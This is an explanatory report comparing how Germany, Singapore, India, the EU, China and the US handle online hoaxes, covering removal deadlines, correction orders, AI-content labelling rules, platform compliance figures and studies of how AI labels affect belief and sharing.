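Taiwan's fines applied to paid advertisements, but most hoaxes are ordinary posts, which go online as soon as users upload them. Germany, Singapore and India have passed laws to get some of these posts removed or corrected quickly. China, the European Union and India require labels on AI-made content, and platforms can attach these labels before anyone has checked whether a post is true. Platforms in Germany usually removed posts they judged unlawful within a day of a complaint, but there seems to be no evidence that any of these laws sped up corrections of hoaxes.

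### What a platform owes for leaving a hoax online

Days after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted fake advertisements for T-shirts joking about the attack on America Online (AOL), then a leading American internet service. The posts told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them, and he received death threats. Zeran sued AOL for taking too long to remove the posts and refusing to publish a retraction. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled against him under Section 230, the 1996 law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post.

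The judges worried that services would delete almost anything people complained about if a complaint could make them liable. Under their reading, an American platform can usually leave up a post it knows is false without being liable to the people the post harms. Congress has since made a narrow exception in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours from a victim's request to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones.

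The EU's Digital Services Act keeps the rule that a platform can become liable for an illegal post if it knows about the post and doesn't act promptly, but sets no deadline in hours. It also requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year how their services might harm elections, public debate or public health, and to reduce those risks. Most hoaxes aren't illegal, so platforms don't have to remove each one. But the European Commission can fine the largest platforms for neglecting the risk that hoaxes create together.

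*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites the €120 million fine that the Commission imposed on X under this act in December 2025. The breaches concerned X's paid blue check marks, its advertising database and researchers' access to its data, not its handling of any false post. However, accounts that had bought check marks helped spread the fake Pentagon explosion.

### Germany's 24-hour limit

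Germany's parliament had earlier gone further by setting fixed deadlines. The Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017), usually called the NetzDG, applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in the country. After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove a "manifestly unlawful" post, and generally seven days in less clear cases.

The law covered a post only if it broke one of a list of criminal laws, of which there were 22 by late 2022, according to Google's *Entfernungen von Inhalten nach dem Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, a report on removals from YouTube. Most concern offences such as incitement, threats, extremist symbols and images of child abuse. Defamation is the main listed offence that involves a false claim, so the law probably would not have covered a hoax that accuses nobody, like the fake Pentagon picture.

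The deadline was also loosest for the posts most like hoaxes. A network could take longer than seven days if the decision depended on whether a factual claim was false, and it could ask the poster to respond before deciding. The extra time is reasonable, because a reviewer can recognise a swastika at once but has to investigate an accusation of theft.

Even the 24-hour limit would do little to reduce views of a post that spreads quickly, because a post with a half-life of six hours gets about 94% of its views in the first day.

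Companies could be fined up to €50 million, but only for systematic failures (The Future of Free Speech, 2023). The authorities also needed a court to rule that a particular post was unlawful before they could punish a company over it. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) reported that a €5 million fine on Facebook was the only final one by September 2021 and attributed it to a faulty compliance report, while The Future of Free Speech mentions a fine for a complaint form that was too hard to find. Germany later fined Telegram, a messaging service, €5.125 million for lacking a complaint channel and a legal representative in the country. None of these fines was for removing a post late.

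### How quickly platforms removed posts in Germany

The law made networks publish reports every six months on the complaints they received and how long removals took. *NetzDG-Berichte* (Gollatz, Riedl and Pohlmann, 2018) compared the first set. The table adds two later reports from the companies.

| Platform and period | Items reported | Acted on | Within 24 hours, of those acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
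| Facebook, first half of 2018 | 1,704 | 21% | 76% |
| YouTube, first half of 2018 | 241,827 | 24% | 93% |
| Twitter, first half of 2018 | 264,818 | 11% | 98% |
| YouTube, second half of 2022 | 233,440 | 14% | 86% |
| Twitter, first half of 2023 | 1,101,456 | 24% | 95% |

The rows aren't fully comparable. Facebook's 76% is a percentage of reports rather than posts, and YouTube's 86% covers only the roughly 5,200 items it found unlawful under the NetzDG, not the larger number it removed under its own rules. Facebook received so few complaints partly because its NetzDG form was separate from its ordinary reporting button, whereas YouTube combined the two.

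Twitter (2023) dealt with 74% of the posts it acted on as intentional defamation, meaning knowingly spreading a falsehood about someone, within 24 hours, compared with 95% for all offences. It acted on only 6% of complaints about intentional defamation, compared with 24% of complaints overall. In 13,026 of the cases where Twitter took action, the decision depended on disputed facts, but it asked the poster to respond in just 153.

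All these times are measured from the complaint. A post that circulated for two days before anyone complained could still count as removed within 24 hours, so the reports don't show how long posts were up in total. They also include no comparable times from before the law. Earlier German government figures, quoted in a Council of Europe document, cover the share of criminal content that platforms deleted after user reports (90% on YouTube, 39% on Facebook and 1% on Twitter), not how quickly they deleted it.

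### What the studies of the German law measured

Andres and Slivko tested whether the law reduced hate speech on Twitter by comparing followers of Germany's right-wing populist party, the AfD, with followers of a similar party in Austria, where people speak the same language but the law didn't apply. From random samples of 5,500 followers of each party, they kept 1,337 users who had posted original tweets and whose country they could establish. They used software to score how hateful each tweet was, then compared the change in Germany with the change in Austria.

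The law reduced the number of original hateful tweets on migration-related topics by 10%, or about one insulting tweet per user every two months. The average intensity of hate on these topics fell by about two percentage points. Tweets on other topics didn't change. Andres and Slivko consider these estimates a lower bound because the law had some effect on users outside Germany. They could not use their data to separate the effect of Twitter deleting tweets from that of users choosing milder words or moving to other platforms.

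Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, collected all tweets containing the word "refugee" and compared users whose tweets had been the most toxic before the law with other users. The toxicity of these tweets fell by 19% among the most toxic quarter of users and by about 5% among AfD followers.

They also found that crimes against refugees fell by a further 1% after the law in towns where the number of AfD Facebook followers per resident was one standard deviation higher. A separate comparison with 21 other countries suggested that Germany had about 250 fewer hate crimes of all kinds each year.

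Neither study measured hoaxes or the speed of removal. The second study's Twitter data included only tweets still online when the researchers collected them, so it left out both tweets that Twitter removed after an hour and tweets it removed after a week, although many more people would have seen the latter.

User numbers on platforms covered by the law rose by 8.1% relative to other platforms and other countries. If stricter moderation attracts users, removing posts may cost a platform less than its managers fear. The researchers caution that this doesn't make moderation profitable, since people have to review the complaints.

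### Singapore's correction orders

Singapore's law aims to correct false posts and usually leaves them online. Under the *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (Singapore Statutes Online), a minister can order a correction if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister thinks an order is in the public interest. The order can go to the platform or to the person who posted the claim, even if they believed it.

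The poster must publish a notice that the statement is false, give the government's version of the facts, or both. A platform must show its notice to everyone in Singapore who opens the post after a set time. The notice must be easy to see, close to the false claim and understandable without clicking a link. Ministers can also order a platform to block the post and require newspapers and broadcasters to publish a correction.

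The order can also require certain large platforms to notify users they know saw the post. Such notices, like the warnings Rob Leathern proposed for people who click on scam ads, could make up for much of the harm of a late correction.

A person who disobeys an order risks a fine of up to S$20,000 and a year in prison. A platform that disobeys faces a fine of up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day it continues to disobey after conviction. Under the Act, anyone convicted of accepting payment for a service they know will help spread a falsehood must normally hand over the amount they received, on top of any fine or prison sentence. According to the POFMA Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the government can officially list a website that has carried at least three different falsehoods under active orders within six months. The Act then restricts earning money from the site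 or funding it.

The Act sets no deadline for the minister, and the order can come late. *Issuance of Directions under the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act* (2020), from Singapore's Ministry of Law, concerned a Facebook post of 15 May 2020 that misdescribed the Act. The government ordered the page and Facebook to correct it 12 days later. *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2023), from the Ministry of Finance, concerned an article by the opposition politician Kenneth Jeyaretnam that had been online for 11 days when the order came. Two cases can't establish a typical delay, and ministers may act faster in emergencies. But after 11 or 12 days, only a notice sent to people who had already seen the post or article would reach much of its audience.

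### India's three-hour limit

India announced new rules on AI-made content on 10 February 2026 and put them into force ten days later. Platforms must now remove or block content within three hours of a government or court order, down from 36 (ThePrint, *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs*, 2026). The limit is two hours for complaints about intimate images or impersonation (Singh, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, 2026). A platform that doesn't comply can lose its legal immunity for users' posts.

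Officials argued that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral, and the half-life formula supports this. If officials ordered removal the moment a post appeared and the platform used all the time allowed, a post with a six-hour half-life would get 98% of its views before removal under the old limit and 29% under the new one. But somebody in the government first has to notice the post and decide to act. If that takes 12 hours, the post will have had 82% of its views by the new deadline. There seem to be no public figures on how long officials take to issue orders or how often platforms meet the limit.

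Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) reports that platforms must also look for unlawful AI content themselves. Automatic detection could save the time officials take to notice a post, but it also increases the risk of removing lawful posts.

### Over-removal and the power it gives governments

Removal deadlines give platforms a reason to remove anything doubtful, because they can be penalized for leaving an unlawful post online but usually not for removing a lawful one. Meta, by contrast, had a reason to keep suspected scam advertisers, since a mistaken ban cost it income. Critics of the German law, including Human Rights Watch, also objected that private companies would decide what people may say. A Google spokesperson said the required speed left too little time for careful consideration.

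Platforms in the German reports rejected at least three quarters of the complaints in every row of the table above, so they don't appear to have simply deleted whatever people complained about. The law's designers had also limited fines to systematic failures so that platforms would not be fined for a single wrong decision. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no increase in tweets about censorship and no sign that people stopped discussing controversial politics.

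None of this shows how many removed posts were lawful. A platform can reject 76% of complaints and still wrongly uphold many of the others. Andres and Slivko note that the government's own 2020 evaluation lacked the data to judge the quality of removal decisions. Twitter made 58% of its removals in early 2023 under its own rules, which apply worldwide, so a mistaken deletion after a German complaint could affect readers everywhere.

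There is also evidence that platforms remove too little illegal content. The Digital Services Act has taken precedence over the NetzDG, which stopped applying to YouTube on 25 August 2023, according to Google's *Removals under the Network Enforcement Law*. *Rights without reach* (2025), by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, has since found that illegal content often stays online and that Meta's removals have declined. REspect! (2026), a German body that reports illegal posts to platforms, had better results in 2025, when platforms removed or restricted 80% of what it reported. HateAid found that YouTube had the lowest removal rate, while REspect! found that it had one of the highest, but REspect! had reported only 34 items there.

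The risk of political misuse depends mostly on who gives the order.

| Law | Who decides | Time allowed | What the audience sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2017 | The platform, after a complaint | 24 hours, or generally 7 days | The post disappears |
| Singapore, 2019 | A minister | Set in each order | Usually the post with a notice |
| India, 2026 | The government or a court | 3 hours from the order | The post disappears |

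In Singapore, the minister who orders a correction may belong to the government that the post criticises. Under the Act, the public interest includes preventing a loss of public confidence in the government. WILMAP's *Correction Directions Issued to Opposition Politician, Controversial Facebook User, and Facebook* (2019) lists the recipients of the first three orders. Anyone who disagrees with an order must first ask the same minister to change or cancel it and can then go to court, but must normally keep the notice up in the meantime. The court can cancel the order if the statement was true or was not a statement of fact, but not because the minister misjudged the public interest.

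One advantage of Singapore's method over removal is that readers can usually still see the disputed post and judge the government's answer for themselves. In India, the post is often no longer visible to readers. In November 2026 the legal news site LiveLaw (2026) asked the Delhi High Court to restore two videos that Instagram had restricted in India, both reporting on Supreme Court proceedings.

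Six days after the court took up LiveLaw's case, an official of the youth wing of Congress, India's main opposition party, filed another petition there, accusing Meta's automated systems of suppressing lawful political speech. The petition came after posts by the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi were blocked. Sinha (2026), in *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*, attributes a surge of restrictions on Meta's platforms to the automated mandate.

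Users may not know why their post was removed. Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) reported in October that the rules didn't require anyone to tell them, but that a High Court had held that natural justice does require it. In early December the ministry advised platforms to pass its notices on to affected users, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advice doesn't cover blocking orders issued under a separate section of India's technology law.

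### Labels required before anybody checks the claim

A platform doesn't need to know whether a post is true to label it as AI-made. The company whose software generates a video knows that it is artificial and can mark the file before anyone posts it. X's rule for war videos and many American state laws on election deepfakes also rely on disclosure, but they cover only certain subjects. Laws in China, the EU and India apply much more widely.

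China's AI labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. AI services must add visible or audible labels to content that could mislead people and put hidden information about its origin in the file. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove the marks. Platforms check each file and label it as AI-generated if the hidden information shows that AI made it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform finds only traces of AI. These grades help when the evidence is weak, but they show how sure the platform is that AI was used, not how sure it is about the claim.

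Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make AI generators to mark the output in a way that software can detect, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose them clearly by the time a viewer first sees them. The disclosure duty doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional use, and satire needs only a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide revenue for breaches.

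The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving makers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add their marks, but did not propose delaying the publishers' duty.

India's new rules make large platforms ask users whether a post is AI-made, check the answer by technical means and label AI-made posts, according to Chambers, a legal directory. The rules exclude text, according to Mondaq, a legal news service, so an AI-written Reddit confession like the food-delivery hoax would need no label. India dropped a draft requirement that the label cover 10% of the picture and now requires only that it be prominent.

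### The Sora videos of Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa hit Jamaica on 28 October 2025, four weeks after OpenAI released an app for its video generator, Sora. Fake videos of the storm spread on TikTok and other platforms, including one of sharks in a hotel swimming pool and another of Kingston's airport in ruins. Sora put a moving watermark on its videos and added information about their origin to the files. The watermark was still visible on some of these clips.

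A platform that checked this information could have labelled such a video during upload, before anyone watched it. A journalist debunking the airport video would first have had to find out what state the airport was in, during a hurricane that had cut power and telephone lines.

An AI label wouldn't have helped a traveller who wanted to know whether the airport was damaged, since an AI reconstruction of real damage elsewhere in Jamaica would have carried the same label. The traveller would have learned from a correction that the airport was still standing. Old footage of another storm, which is just as misleading as an AI video, would have received no label, and some people would have taken that as a sign that the footage was real.

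### How often platforms label AI posts

In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded a Sora video with its origin information intact to eight large platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice that the video wasn't real, and it put that notice in the description, which many people never open. In an earlier and broader audit, *Indicator* published 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled about 30%.

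In both audits, the people posting didn't declare the AI, and a hoaxer wouldn't either. A hoaxer could also, for instance, crop out the watermark or record the screen, so the 30% figure is probably too high for deliberate hoaxes, though platforms may have improved since then. Both audits predate India's rules and the EU's starting date, and there seems to be no published audit that compares labelling before and after any of these laws took effect.

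### What a label does to belief and sharing

In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, Chloe Wittenberg, Ziv Epstein and colleagues tested labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Some labels explained that AI had made a post, and others warned that the post could mislead. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, but labels that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post, for example by sharing it. Someone may doubt a video of sharks in a pool but still send it to friends because it's funny.

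For *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made*, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a program had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labeling a headline false.

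The two studies disagree about sharing, perhaps because one used social media posts and the other plain headlines. Both found that an AI label weakens belief, but in Altay and Gilardi's study it did not help readers tell true claims from false ones. Their participants tended to assume that AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision. A label meant for hoaxes could therefore reduce readers' trust in a relief agency that used AI to illustrate an accurate flood warning.
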